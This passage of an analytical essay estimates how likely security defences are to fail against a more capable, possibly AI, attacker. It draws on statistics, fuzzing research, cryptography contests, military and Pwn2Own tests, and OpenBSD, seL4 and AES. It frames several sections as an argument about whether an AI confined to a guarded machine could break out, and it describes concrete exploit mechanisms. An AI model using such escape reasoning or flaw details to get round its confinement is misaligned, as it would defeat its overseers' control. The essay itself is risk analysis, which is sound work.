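The 14 per cent is a ceiling, not a best guess. A common way to make a best guess is Laplace's rule of succession, 1/(n + 2), which gives 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent. It assumes that every value of q seemed equally likely before the first attempt. If the chance really is 14 per cent per attempt, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of the next twenty attempts will succeed, so twenty failures don't rule out a very probable success in the next twenty.

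The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed a success. If defenders notice only half of the successful intrusions, the ceiling after twenty apparent failures doubles to 28 per cent. When a study reports that a drug caused no harm, the medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harm, and how many patients they followed for how long. *Missing data as data*, an article on what statisticians can infer from silence, points out that if 99 per cent of a city's residents report that they had no burglary, burglary is at least rare there, but the same report from 10 per cent of them is much weaker evidence.

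Sceptics can also select their evidence. In another invented example, attackers make twenty attempts on each of 1,000 systems, and every attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success. About 12 systems survive by luck. If a sceptic picks one of the 12 because it has never been broken and applies the formula, the resulting ceiling is 14 per cent, below the true 20 per cent. The formula is valid for a system chosen before anyone knew the results of the attempts.

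The assumption that matters most for a future AI is that the next attacker resembles the earlier ones. PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, relays Anthropic's account of a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used library for handling video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without exposing the flaw. If we treat those runs as independent attempts, the formula puts the chance of exposing the flaw at no more than about one in 1.7 million per run. That may well have been correct for those tools, but the runs could not be used to estimate the chances of Claude Mythos Preview, which found the flaw.

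### How to estimate the chance of something new

A count of failures concerns attempts on one system. Good–Turing estimation is a different method, used to estimate the chance that the next discovery will be of a kind nobody has seen before. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it during the Second World War while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher. Part of each message's key was a group of three letters that the sender picked from a book, and senders picked some groups much more often than others. Turing wanted to know how likely the next message was to use a group the codebreakers had not yet seen.

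The estimate is

f₁ / n,

where n is the number of messages so far and f₁ is the number of groups that have appeared exactly once. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of an online textbook on software testing, tries it on a simplified simulation. In 2,000 messages, 1,009 different groups appeared, 802 of them once. The estimate is 802/2,000, or 40.1 per cent. Of the next 1,000 simulated messages, 41.2 per cent used a group that had not appeared in the first 2,000. The calculation made no use of the total number of possible groups, which was 17,576.

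It may seem odd that the groups somebody has seen should reveal anything about the groups nobody has seen. The reason is that a rare group has almost the same chance of being in either position. Suppose a particular group turns up in each message with probability r. The chance that it is absent from n messages and then appears in the next one is

r(1 − r)ⁿ.

The chance that it appears exactly once in n messages is nr(1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹, and dividing by n gives

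r(1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹.

The two expressions differ only by a factor of 1 − r, which is close to 1 for anything rare. Summing one expression over all the groups gives the chance of something new, and summing the other gives the expected value of f₁/n.

The same method could in principle estimate how likely new exploits are to belong to undiscovered classes. Suppose a catalogue contains 200 exploits sorted by class, and six classes have only one exploit each. The chance that the next exploit belongs to a new class is then about 6/200, or 3 per cent. If discoveries continue in the same way, the chance that at least one of the next hundred belongs to a new class is about 95 per cent. With these figures, it would be reasonable to expect more new classes, but also to expect nearly all new exploits to belong to known ones.

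A real catalogue would give a less reliable estimate. Dividing buffer overflows into a dozen finer classes creates more classes with one member, which raises the estimate. An editor who prints the first exploit of a new class but rejects the tenth of an old one also raises it, by increasing the share of classes seen once. The method works best where a machine does the counting and records everything.

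### Böhme's estimates for software testing

Automated software testing meets both conditions. A fuzzer is a program that runs another program on millions of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Before 2018, someone who had run a fuzzer for a week without a crash had no good way to tell what that result meant. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treated the problem as one of ecology. An ecologist who traps insects in a rainforest wants to know how many species the traps have missed. In Böhme's version, the inputs are the insects, and two inputs belong to the same species if they take the same path through the program's code.

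His main example is a week-long run of AFL, then the leading fuzzer, on a library that reads JPEG images. After twelve hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is 447 divided by 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million, which means one new path every minute and a half. After a day, AFL had tried 124.8 million inputs, and 95 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimate had dropped to about 8 in 10 million, or one new path every fifteen minutes.

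AFL had found no crash by then. Any input that caused a crash would by definition belong to a species not yet seen, so the chance that the next input causes a crash can't be higher than the chance that it belongs to a new species. The estimate is therefore an upper bound on the remaining risk per input, at least for the kinds of error that the testing tools can recognise. It uses more information than a count of failures because it also reflects whether the fuzzer is still seeing new behaviour.

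Estimating how many paths remain is harder. The first day's data implied a total of about 5,200, but AFL had already found 5,392 by the end of the week. The data were even more misleading just before the six-hour mark, when the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000. AFL then suddenly found many more. Böhme reports that the extrapolation could not predict such surges, though they became rarer and smaller as the run went on.

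The surges happen because AFL learns. It keeps any input that reaches new code and makes variations on it, so one lucky input can open up a whole region of the program. This breaks the assumption that each path has a fixed chance of being found. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk for such fuzzers. To bring the true risk below a chosen threshold, an engineer may have to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer than the estimate suggests.

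Estimates can also be too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, looked at estimates that count pieces of code instead of whole paths. In their example of an imaginary program, the hundredth input is unusual and runs a thousand pieces of code that no other input has reached. The estimated "probability" of finding something new then jumps from 0.04 to 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached something unique. There are three, which gives an estimate of 0.03. On eight real programs, their method's median error was a fifth of the Good–Turing estimate's.

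The true number of reachable paths in a large program is unknown, so these estimates are hard to check. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, propose generating large artificial programs whose reachable code is known in advance and testing the estimators on them. For real programs, they propose a consistency test. The estimators often use data grouped into fifteen-minute blocks, and regrouping the same data into hourly blocks should not change the estimate much.

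### When the searcher changes

All of these estimates describe a particular searcher as well as a particular program. Böhme states that they hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. Similarly, a survey of the world's rainforests that leaves out Madagascar will miss the many species that live only there. Some code runs only if a file begins with a particular identifying number. If a fuzzer never generates that number, its Good–Turing estimate may fall almost to zero while that code remains entirely untested. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of discovery by AI, applies the same restriction to any system that generates candidates. The estimate gives the chance that another sample from the current generator will be new.

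Böhme describes a one-line error in Suricata, a program that detects network intrusions. Fuzzers had tested Suricata for years without finding the error, which could have let an attacker disrupt the service. A person found it by reading the code carefully.

People differ from one another in the same way. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 bug bounty programmes, in which organisations pay outsiders to report flaws. Each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of flaws in a given programme, but the total found grew faster than the number of researchers who joined. This fits an older theory that each person has a different mixture of skills and habits, and so finds flaws that others miss.

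The rate of discovery also fell as a programme aged, to about 40 per cent of its earlier level by the time the programme was ten times as old. Maillart and colleagues found that researchers were leaving for newer programmes, so the decline does not show that the flaws were running out.

The argument about superhuman attackers assumes an attacker unlike any in the record, so human failures can't set an upper limit on its chance of success. If twenty expert teams have failed to break a system, the 14 per cent limit applies only to another team of the same sort. Human results can set a lower limit, provided that the AI can do whatever the human teams did and starts with the same access. If such teams succeed in a tenth of their attempts, the AI should succeed at least that often. That rate has to come from a count that includes the failures, because a rate calculated from famous successes would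 be far too high. To get an upper limit, testers would have to run the AI against the system, record every attempt, and restart the count from zero when a better model came out.

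## How often did attackers win when every attempt was counted?

A few records of attacks include the failures. They come from contests to choose new encryption methods, military tests of weapons, and competitions in which hackers attack well-defended products for money. Attackers' success rates varied so much across these that one overall rate would be meaningless.

### The contest for quantum-proof encryption

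In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers to propose replacements for the encryption that Shor's method would break. Teams submitted 82 proposals, and 69 entered the first round, according to *A Survey on Code-Based Cryptography* (2022). Anyone could then attack them for as long as they liked, using the full specifications and the designers' code. NIST invited the teams to attack one another's designs, and *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) describes the result as an arms race.

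NIST published the list in December 2017, before anyone knew which designs would resist attack. It includes designs that nobody ever broke as well as those broken within days, so the unbroken ones remain on the public record.

The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, who had entered his own designs, counted the results in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023). He counted a design as broken if its smallest version was known to be easier to break than AES-128, a standard cipher with 2¹²⁸ possible keys.

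| Group of designs | Share broken by November 2023 |
|---|---|
| All 69 first-round submissions | 48% |
| Submissions still unbroken at the end of round one | 25% |
| Submissions that NIST chose for round two | 36% |

The first two percentages are enough to work out when the designs fell. Since 48 per cent of 69 is 33, and x of those fell in the first round,

(33 − x) / (69 − x) = 0.25,

which gives x = 21. Attackers broke 21 designs in the thirteen months of the first round and 12 of the other 48 in the nearly five years that followed. As a yearly rate, that is a drop from about 28 per cent to about 6.

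The drop is expected, because the weakest designs are broken first. But 6 per cent a year is still high for designs that should protect secrets for decades. If the rate stayed at that level, nearly half the survivors of the first round would be broken within ten years.

NIST's own choices did worse than the unbroken designs as a whole, even though its experts were looking for designs that would last. Differences in attention probably explain some of the gap. Cryptographers have little reason to spend a year on a design that is out of the contest, so a rejected design may be unbroken only because people stopped trying to break it. Bernstein cautions that the true failure rates could be much higher than the known ones.

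The definition of a break, however, makes attackers look more successful than they would be in practice. An attack that needs 2¹²⁰ steps counts, although no computer could finish it, and designers can sometimes restore the lost security with larger keys. The 48 per cent also includes designs that nobody would have put into use, because any team with a complete proposal could enter. The 36 per cent is more relevant to how well expert-approved designs resist attack.

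### SIKE, a late surprise

SIKE, a design that NIST's experts approved three times, was broken completely. It used elliptic curves, the mathematical objects behind much of today's encryption, in an unusual way. The curves can be pictured as junctions in a huge network, where each road is a mathematical map from one curve to another. Two users each take a secret walk through the network and publish the curve where they end. By combining walks, they can reach the same final curve, which gives them a shared key. An eavesdropper sees only the published curves and would have to reconstruct one of the walks, and nobody knew a fast way to do that.

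To make the exchange work, each user also had to publish what the secret walk did to certain known points on the starting curve. Cryptographers knew that this revealed extra information, and for years they looked for a way to use it. In July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE, whose underlying scheme dated from 2011, to the fourth round of the contest.

Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, at KU Leuven, published an attack that used the extra points. It relied on a 1997 theorem by Ernst Kani about gluing two curves into a two-dimensional object. The attacker guesses a short stretch of the secret walk and does a long calculation on the glued object, which splits into two curves at the end only if the guess was right. The attacker can so recover the walk one stretch at a time, as with the password in the timing attack on a login program. Their program took about an hour on a single processor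 core to find a key of the smallest size that SIKE's designers recommended.

Over eleven years of failed attempts, the known attacks on SIKE had not been getting gradually faster, so nobody could have predicted the break by extending a trend. As with the processor flaws of 2018, the key idea had been in print for over two decades. An attacker who knew all of published mathematics would have had a better chance of connecting Kani's theorem with the problem, so SIKE is good evidence for the premise that a more capable searcher finds more.

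Five months earlier, the cryptographer Ward Beullens had broken another entry, Rainbow, a digital signature method that was one of the seven finalists in the contest's third round. The attack took a weekend on a laptop.

### The tally in 2026, and an older contest

Nobody appears to have repeated Bernstein's count since 2023, but the share of designs broken can't have fallen, because a broken design stays broken. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test of whether language models can break ciphers, includes 63 designs that lost the contest. NIST eliminated 37 of these in the first round, 15 in the second, 8 in the third and 3 in the fourth. A design could lose without being broken. Of the three eliminated in the fourth round, only SIKE was broken, and NIST rejected the other two for other reasons.

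By 2026, NIST had chosen five designs as future standards. Nobody had published a practical attack on any of them, although an AI model had found a new quantum attack on related problems.

The contest that chose AES, held from 1997 to 2000, went much better for defenders. Cryptographers quickly found weaknesses in several of the fifteen ciphers entered, and found one in MAGENTA as soon as its designers presented it. But in the twenty years after the contest, nobody published a practical attack on the full version of any of the five finalists.

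An AES-style cipher scrambles data in many simple rounds, and cryptographers had been breaking such ciphers and learning from the results for decades before 1997. If an attack breaks half the rounds, the designer can add more. A post-quantum design depends on one mathematical problem being hard, and a single insight into that problem can break the whole design, as happened to SIKE.

Schemes based on older mathematical problems have done better. Nineteen of the 69 submissions used error-correcting codes, which were invented to repair garbled messages. The survey of such designs lists DAGS, Edon-K, McNie, Ramstake and RLCE, which lost in the first round, and LEDAcrypt, which lost in the second, as broken. Most of these had tried to shrink the very large keys of Robert McEliece's 1978 scheme or to build something new on similar mathematics. Classic McEliece, the entry closest to his original,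 reached the fourth round unbroken.

### Military tests of weapon systems

Attackers have done best in tests where the US Department of Defense has its own teams attack the weapon systems it is developing. Few lists of famous hacks include these tests. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the results of tests from 2012 to 2017 in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). It reported that the testers found flaws that threatened a system's mission in nearly all the weapons under development.

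The testers did not need much time or skill. In one test, two people got initial access to a system within an hour and full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Some teams worked inside a system for long periods without its operators noticing. When testers returned to one system, its developers had corrected only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment. Some officials in charge of these programmes nevertheless told GAO that their systems were secure, and dismissed certain test results as unrealistic.

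GAO did not publish the number of systems in the tests, so "nearly all" can't be turned into a percentage. Finding a serious flaw is also a lower standard than taking control of a system. Some attacks failed, too. Sean Lyngaas, reporting on the audit for the news site CyberScoop, mentions a test in which a weapon system kept out remote attackers but not insiders.

The remaining errors mostly make the systems look safer than they were. According to Newser, GAO called the tests "limited in scope and sophistication". A tester who gets in through a default password has met the test's goal and doesn't need to look for a second route. GAO concluded that the military probably knew of only a fraction of its systems' flaws.

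Selection bias is a small concern here. The military tested these systems because it was buying them, and nobody picked them out afterwards because an attack had worked. They were also expensive, and a foreign government would very much like to disable them, so one might have expected their builders to be careful. GAO blamed the weaknesses on a late start. For years the department had prioritized the security of its office networks and paid much less attention to the computers inside its weapons.

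Hardly any of this involved surprise breaks. Guessing a password isn't a new attack class, and a designer who leaves a default password in place could have foreseen the result. The tests are therefore not evidence for or against undiscovered attack classes. They do show that an attacker can often succeed without a new attack class or superhuman skill, which matters for any forecast about a given target.

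### Experimental processors

In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a bug bounty called FETT (Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering) to test computers designed mainly for security. The designs came from a programme called SSITH, which was developing processors that would block common attacks in hardware, so that a software flaw would no longer let an attacker in. IEEE Spectrum's *Darpa Hacks Its Secure Hardware, Fends Off Most Attacks* describes the aim as immunity to the seven major types of attack on hardware.

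The attackers came from Synack, a security company that DARPA (2020) engaged because it already had a community of vetted researchers. They worked remotely with virtual access to the processors, according to DARPA's 2021 announcement of the test platform's public release. More than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours on the task between July and October 2020, according to DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021). Only ten attacks succeeded, and DARPA reports that the designers deployed and verified three fixes during the programme.

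The researchers made one discovery for every 1,300 hours they spent, or about eight months of full-time work. But the average researcher spent only 22 hours, a short time to learn an unfamiliar processor and then defeat it. Even if ten different people made the ten discoveries, more than 98 per cent of the researchers found nothing.

The Daily Swig, a security news site, reported that researchers tested more than 980 processors. A handful of teams had designed all of them, and most were copies, so a flaw in one copy was also in the others. It would therefore be wrong to divide by 980 and conclude that attackers broke about 1 per cent of the processors.

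DARPA counted the result as a success for the designs, and 13,000 hours of work to find ten flaws does compare well with the hour it took to get into a weapon system. But The Daily Swig lists seven of the flaws as critical and three as high in severity. Most of the critical ones came from interactions between the hardware, its built-in software and the operating system. This fits the fourth premise of the argument about superhuman attackers, that builders cannot check every way the parts affect one another.

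The test also had limits that favoured the defenders. Attackers could not put a probe on the chips or measure their power use, and the designers knew in advance which seven types of attack they were supposed to stop. An attacker with a new type of attack might have done better. An AI system running a thousand copies of itself, each as productive as one of Synack's researchers, could put in 13,000 hours of work in 13 hours.

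### Pwn2Own

Pwn2Own, a contest held several times a year, is a public test of this kind for commercial products. Hackers win cash prizes by demonstrating exploits on current versions of well-known products. The organiser, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, buys zero-days, which are vulnerabilities unknown to those who could fix them, and passes each one to the manufacturer. Contestants register for a target in advance and then have a fixed time to make an exploit work in front of the judges.

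Most reports of these contests give totals that leave out failed attempts. *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* (Gibson, 2026) reported 98 zero-days and $1,262,000 in prizes at the October 2026 contest in Ireland. The year before, the figures were 73 and $1,024,750, according to *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025* (Childs, 2025). *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026) announced 76 more zero-days from a January 2026 contest on car systems. These totals can't give a success rate. One exploit often uses several flaws, so the 98 zero-days came from a contest with a little over 60 entries, according to the schedule in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (Zero Day Initiative, 2026). The rise from 73 to 98 doesn't show that products got weaker either, because it could just as well reflect more entrants.

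The daily results do include the failures. On the first day in Ireland, for instance, the Zero Day Initiative recorded that a team ran out of time with its exploit for a Brother printer. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists 22 entries on the first day of the May 2026 contest, 18 on the second and nine on the third, for a total of 49. The results by target were as follows.

| Target | Entries | Worked | Failed | Withdrawn |
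|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsers | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Windows 11 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Red Hat Linux | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| AI coding agents | 11 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Other AI software | 16 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Microsoft's SharePoint and Exchange, VMware ESXi | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 49 | 36 | 8 | 5 |

Contestants succeeded in 36 of the 44 attempts they went through with, or 82 per cent. If withdrawals count as failures, the rate is 73 per cent.

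Browsers held up best, with one successful attack in six entries. A contestant combined four flaws to break Microsoft Edge and won $175,000. The other five entries had the easier goal of compromising only the renderer, the part of a browser that draws the page. Success would have left the attacker inside the sandbox, a restricted area that keeps a compromised renderer away from the rest of the computer. Two of these entries failed and three never took place. Two years earlier, Manfred Paul alone broke four browsers. Browsers may have become harder to attack since then, but six entries are too few to tell.

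Windows 11 did worst, though its attackers were already running a program on the machine as an ordinary user and had to gain an administrator's powers. The first winner earned $30,000 and the fifth $7,500, because the contest pays less for a target that somebody has already broken. All five used flaws that were new to the organisers. Four exploits worked against Red Hat's version of Linux, and three of them used only new flaws. The Linux results are hard to reconcile with the LessWrong post's claim that the world's search for bugs in the Linux kernel had left few serious flaws within reach.

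Across the whole contest, ten of the 36 successful entries, including all four against Anthropic's coding agents, relied at least partly on a flaw that the manufacturer or another contestant already knew about. Independent searchers evidently find some of the same flaws, which gives defenders a chance to fix a flaw before an attacker uses it. But the other 26 entries depended entirely on flaws that nobody had reported.

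The 82 per cent success rate mostly measures how reliably a rehearsed exploit works on the day of the contest, not a skilled hacker's chance of breaking a random product. Contestants prepare for weeks or months and usually register only when they have an exploit that works at home. People who searched for three months and found nothing don't enter, so the results leave out their time. DARPA's 13,000 hours include the time of everyone who found nothing, which is much of why its processors look so much stronger.

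Contestants also avoid the hardest targets. According to the website anintent, the largest prize in Berlin was $250,000 for breaking out of a virtual machine, a simulated computer, on Microsoft's Hyper-V, and nobody claimed it. None of the 49 entries targeted Hyper-V, so the unclaimed prize doesn't lower the success rate. We can't tell whether people tried in private and failed, thought the prize too small for the work, or had an exploit and preferred to sell it elsewhere. The winners' total for Berlin, which Childs put at $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days, doesn't show which of these happened.

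### Why the rates differ

The results differ partly because they use different units. Bernstein's percentages are shares of designs, DARPA's record gives flaws per hour of work, and the Berlin results give a rate per rehearsed exploit. Bernstein's table counts a design once, whether a thousand people attacked it for six years or nobody looked at it after the first month. If DARPA had counted designs instead of hours, its result might have looked far worse, since ten flaws spread over a handful of designs could have affected most of them.

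But differences in units can't explain why two testers took control of a weapon in a day while hundreds of researchers needed months of combined work for each flaw in DARPA's processors. The weapons' builders had hardly tried to keep such attackers out, while the processors' designers had tried and had a narrower job. Browser makers have spent many years fixing what attackers found, and a browser now puts several barriers in an attacker's way. The AI coding agents at Pwn2Own were new products that run commands on a user's behalf, and attackers succeeded in ten of eleven attempts. Age makes a system more secure only if people have spent the time attacking and repairing it, as they did with the AES finalists.

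An attacker's starting access matters almost as much. Insiders got into the weapon that had kept remote attackers out, and the attackers who succeeded every time against Windows 11 could already run a program on the machine. Insiders' success rate is the better guide for an AI kept on a guarded computer, because the AI is running there from the start.

The objection that famous attacks are a selected sample therefore holds for browsers and well-studied ciphers, where a list of famous breaks exaggerates how often attackers win. For weapon systems, such a list would have understated it. The military kept most of its test results from the public, so before GAO's audit an outsider would have found few examples of hacked weapons and might have judged the weapons safe, even though testers were getting into almost every one they tried.

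## What does it show that some systems have never been broken?

There are three possible explanations when a system has no publicly known break-ins, as was true of most American weapons before GAO's audit. The system may be strong, capable attackers may never have seriously tried to break it, or somebody may have broken it and kept quiet, as the military's testers did.

All three explanations predict the same public record, so choosing between them takes other evidence. To separate strength from neglect, it helps to know who attacked the system, for how long, and how well the same people do against other systems. It also helps when a new kind of searcher comes along, because the first thorough search should turn up old, simple flaws if the system survived through neglect, but little that matters if it is strong. AI models thoroughly searched several well-known systems in 2026. It is harder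 to test whether a break has been kept secret. The best clues come from leaked documents and from whether the people most likely to know of a break still trust the system with their own secrets.

### OpenBSD and its two holes

OpenBSD is a free operating system whose volunteer developers have made security their main aim since the 1990s. Until June 2002 its website advertised five years without a remote hole in the default install. Then Mark Dowd of Internet Security Systems disclosed a flaw in OpenBSD's remote login program that gave outsiders complete control of the machine. A second hole followed in 2007, and OpenBSD (2026) now advertises "Only two remote holes in the default install". *OpenBSD 8.0 arrives with security record still intact* (2026) reports that the project's founder, Theo de Raadt, repeated the claim in October 2026 and said the record covered more than thirty years.

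The claim is narrower than it sounds. "Remote" excludes attacks by anyone who already has an account or a running program on the machine. "Default install" excludes services the owner has to switch on, and OpenBSD switches on very few by default. A "hole" has to give the attacker control, so a crash doesn't count.

The developers apply these definitions themselves, and at first they did not count the 2007 flaw. Core Security's *OpenBSD's IPv6 mbufs Remote Kernel Buffer Overflow* (2007) includes a timeline of the dispute. In February Core, a security company, showed the developers that malformed network packets could crash OpenBSD. They replied that they no longer used the word "vulnerability" for such bugs, and that it would be surprising if anyone could use this one to run code. On 5 March Core had a program that used it to run code. OpenBSD still labelled the repair a "reliability fix"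 on 7 March and changed the label to "security fix" on 9 March. The count on OpenBSD's website then rose from one hole to two, as *A security hole in the OpenBSD IPv6 stack* (2007) noted at the time. If Core had stopped at the crash, the count would presumably have stayed at one.

Other disputes did not change the count. Benson (2001), writing from memory on a Debian mailing list, recalled that OpenBSD had switched off its file-transfer server by default shortly before somebody found a serious hole in it. The project promptly pointed out that the default install was unaffected. In 2019 the security company Qualys found that an attacker could get past the password check of some OpenBSD services by giving a specially chosen user name. Guninski (2019), in *Authentication vulnerabilities in OpenBSD*, asked whether this counted as a remote hole and observed that the website still listed two. These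 exclusions are not dishonest, because switching off services is a real defence. But they mean that the record measures how little a new OpenBSD machine exposes to the network more than how few flaws OpenBSD has.

### A thousand runs with Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 Anthropic's researchers had their model search OpenBSD for flaws about a thousand times, at a total cost of under $20,000. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the most serious flaw the model found. An outsider could use this flaw to crash any OpenBSD machine that answers connections over TCP, the protocol that carries most web and email traffic.

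TCP numbers every byte so the receiver can report which bytes have arrived. With an extension called SACK, which OpenBSD added in 1998, the receiver can report separate ranges, such as bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. The sender keeps a list of the gaps, in this case bytes 11 to 14. When a new report covers a gap, the sender's kernel deletes that gap from the list. When a report reveals another gap further on, the kernel attaches it to the last entry. If a single report covered the only gap on the list and also revealed a new one, the kernel would delete the entry and then try to attach the new gap to it, which would crash the machine.

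This should be impossible, because the reported range would have to start both before the gap and after every byte acknowledged so far. But the byte numbers go up to about 4.3 billion (2³²) and then start again at zero, like the hours on a clock. To decide which of two numbers came first, OpenBSD in effect took the shorter way round the clock. That works for numbers close together, just as 11 o'clock comes shortly before 1 o'clock, but fails for numbers on opposite sides. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported range was plausible but never checked the start. An attacker could therefore place the start about 2³¹ away, halfway round the clock, where OpenBSD's comparisons put it both before the gap and after the last acknowledged byte.

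OpenBSD released a repair on 25 March 2026, two weeks before Anthropic announced the flaw, and again called the repair a reliability fix. Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, thinks that nobody had used the flaw in practice. Bluhm (2026), who prepares many of the project's patches, lists it in *From Report to Patch, the OpenBSD Errata Process* under remote kernel crashes, a separate category from flaws that let an outsider take control. Bluhm also says the flaw was 24 years old, while Anthropic says 27.

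The thousand runs produced several dozen other findings, none of them as serious. So a capable searcher made a real attempt on OpenBSD and did not find the remote takeover that would have ended its record. By the formula for a run of failures, a thousand of them put the chance of success below about 0.3 per cent per run. At $20 a run, finding such a flaw with this model would cost at least about $6,700 on average, which is a small sum for a criminal gang, let alone a government. The calculation also overstates how thorough the search was, because the researchers told each copy of the model to concentrate on a different file, and many files may have had only one look. The run that found the crash cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues say, nobody can know beforehand which run will succeed.

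### What other searchers found in 2026

*OpenBSD sppp_pap_input* (shj, June 2026) describes a flaw in how OpenBSD handled PPP, an old protocol for links between two machines that some broadband connections still use. A machine can identify itself over PPP by sending a name and a password, each with a number that gives its length. OpenBSD compared only as many characters as the sender declared, so if the sender declared lengths of zero, it compared nothing, found no mismatch and let the sender in.

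The mistake dated from July 1999. A neighbouring routine in the same file, for a different login method, checked the lengths correctly. The attack worked only if the attacker was on the same network segment and the owner had set up this kind of login, so the default install was safe. The reporter rated the severity as high, while INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55706* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government catalogue of flaws, lists it as medium, at 5.8 out of 10. OpenBSD's developers fixed the flaw within two days.

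*Big Fish* (Griffiths 2026) describes an older mistake that gave attackers more control. The security company Calif used it to turn an ordinary user of an OpenBSD machine into an administrator. Programs can share a region of memory, and the kernel counts how many are attached to it so that it knows when to free the region. About 37 years earlier, before OpenBSD existed, a programmer had given this counter 16 bits, so it could not go above 32,767. Calif's program attached itself 127 times and then made 259 copies of itself, for a total of 32,893 attachments, which made the counter wrap round to −32,643. The kernel could then free memory that programs were still using, and Calif used this together with another flaw to take over the kernel.

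In the autumn, OpenBSD also fixed a memory overflow in the kernel that an outsider could trigger, though only on certain processors and only if the owner had set up protected network links in one particular mode. In November it fixed a flaw that let someone logged in at the machine's console become administrator.

These results suggest that the parts of OpenBSD that few people use were neglected. The PPP password check was wrong for 27 years, although the project is famous for auditing its code and a careful reader could have spotted the error in minutes. Strength better explains the record of the small part that a fresh install exposes to the network. Attackers have had good reason to concentrate on that part, and by mid-November 2026 the year's searches had produced a crash but no third hole by OpenBSD's count, though somebody may be keeping one secret. The slogan offers little reassurance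 about confining an AI to an OpenBSD machine, because the AI would start with the local access that Calif's exploit needs.

### seL4 and the helicopter

The case for seL4, a small operating-system core, or kernel, is based on a mathematical proof rather than on how long it has gone unbroken. Its developers proved that the kernel behaves exactly as its specification requires. The specification never allows the kernel to write past the end of a piece of memory, so buffer overflows are impossible wherever the proof applies. The same reasoning can rule out other common programming errors. The developers also extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs. Otherwise the compiler, which translates source code into binary, could introduce flaws of its own.

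The proof rests on assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* warns of possible faults in the hand-written assembly code, the boot code, and the code that manages caches and address translation. People have reviewed these parts by hand. The developers also assume that the hardware works as documented and that no device bypasses the kernel to write to memory. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, lists timing, which Spectre exploited, as another limit. Andronick's *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* adds that the proofs cover only some configurations of seL4, and that a system built on a verified kernel can still be badly designed.

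DARPA tested seL4 in practice in a programme called HACMS, which ran from 2012 to 2017. When the programme began, attackers could easily take over the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Boeing engineers rebuilt its software, using seL4 to keep the parts of its mission computer separate. In 2015 DARPA gave a team of professional attackers six weeks to attack it. They began with control of the part that ran the camera, and knew more about the system than a real enemy would, but they could not get out of that part or disturb the helicopter's flight.

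By the formula for a run of failures, one failed attempt rules out only success rates above 95 per cent, which is almost nothing. The trial is more informative if we know how such a team does against ordinary aircraft. Suppose it gets into nine out of ten. Its failure is then ten times as probable for an aircraft it can't break as for an ordinary one, so the odds that the helicopter was strong go up tenfold. The tests that GAO audited suggest that nine out of ten is plausible. But "strong" here means only strong enough to stop that team for six weeks. To extend the result to a better attacker, we have to rely on the proof and ask whether any of its assumptions could fail in a way that lets the attacker in.

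By late 2026, nobody appears to have announced a flaw that an AI tool found in seL4's verified code, or published a count of AI attempts to find one. Without such a count, we can't tell whether good searches failed or nobody ran them.

### AES

Neglect can't explain why AES, the cipher that won the contest of 1997 to 2000, remains unbroken. It protects bank transfers, phones and state secrets, and breaking it would make a cryptographer's career. The best-known attack on the full cipher dates from 2011, when Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger showed how to recover a 128-bit key in about 2¹²⁶ steps. Trying every key takes 2¹²⁸, so the attack is about four times as fast. On a machine that performed a billion billion steps a second, it would take about three trillion years. Later refinements have made little difference.

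Attacks on weakened versions of a system are a better guide to how close cryptographers have come to breaking it. The 128-bit version of AES has ten rounds. By 2000 cryptographers had an attack on seven rounds that was slightly faster than trying every key. In 2013 the best attack of this sort still reached only seven, though it needed much less computation. Attacks on SIKE also seemed to be making no progress until the month it was broken, so a lack of progress is weaker evidence than it seems. But AES has lasted more than twice as long as SIKE did, with many more people attacking it.

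The remaining possibility is that someone has broken AES in secret. In 2003 the US government approved AES for top-secret documents, which it would probably not have done if its codebreakers knew of a practical attack that a rival might also find. A document that Edward Snowden later leaked described AES as difficult to attack and credited the National Security Agency with only a handful of techniques. But both pieces of evidence are old, and in late 2026 officials warned of unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use, which is a reason not to rely on them too heavily.

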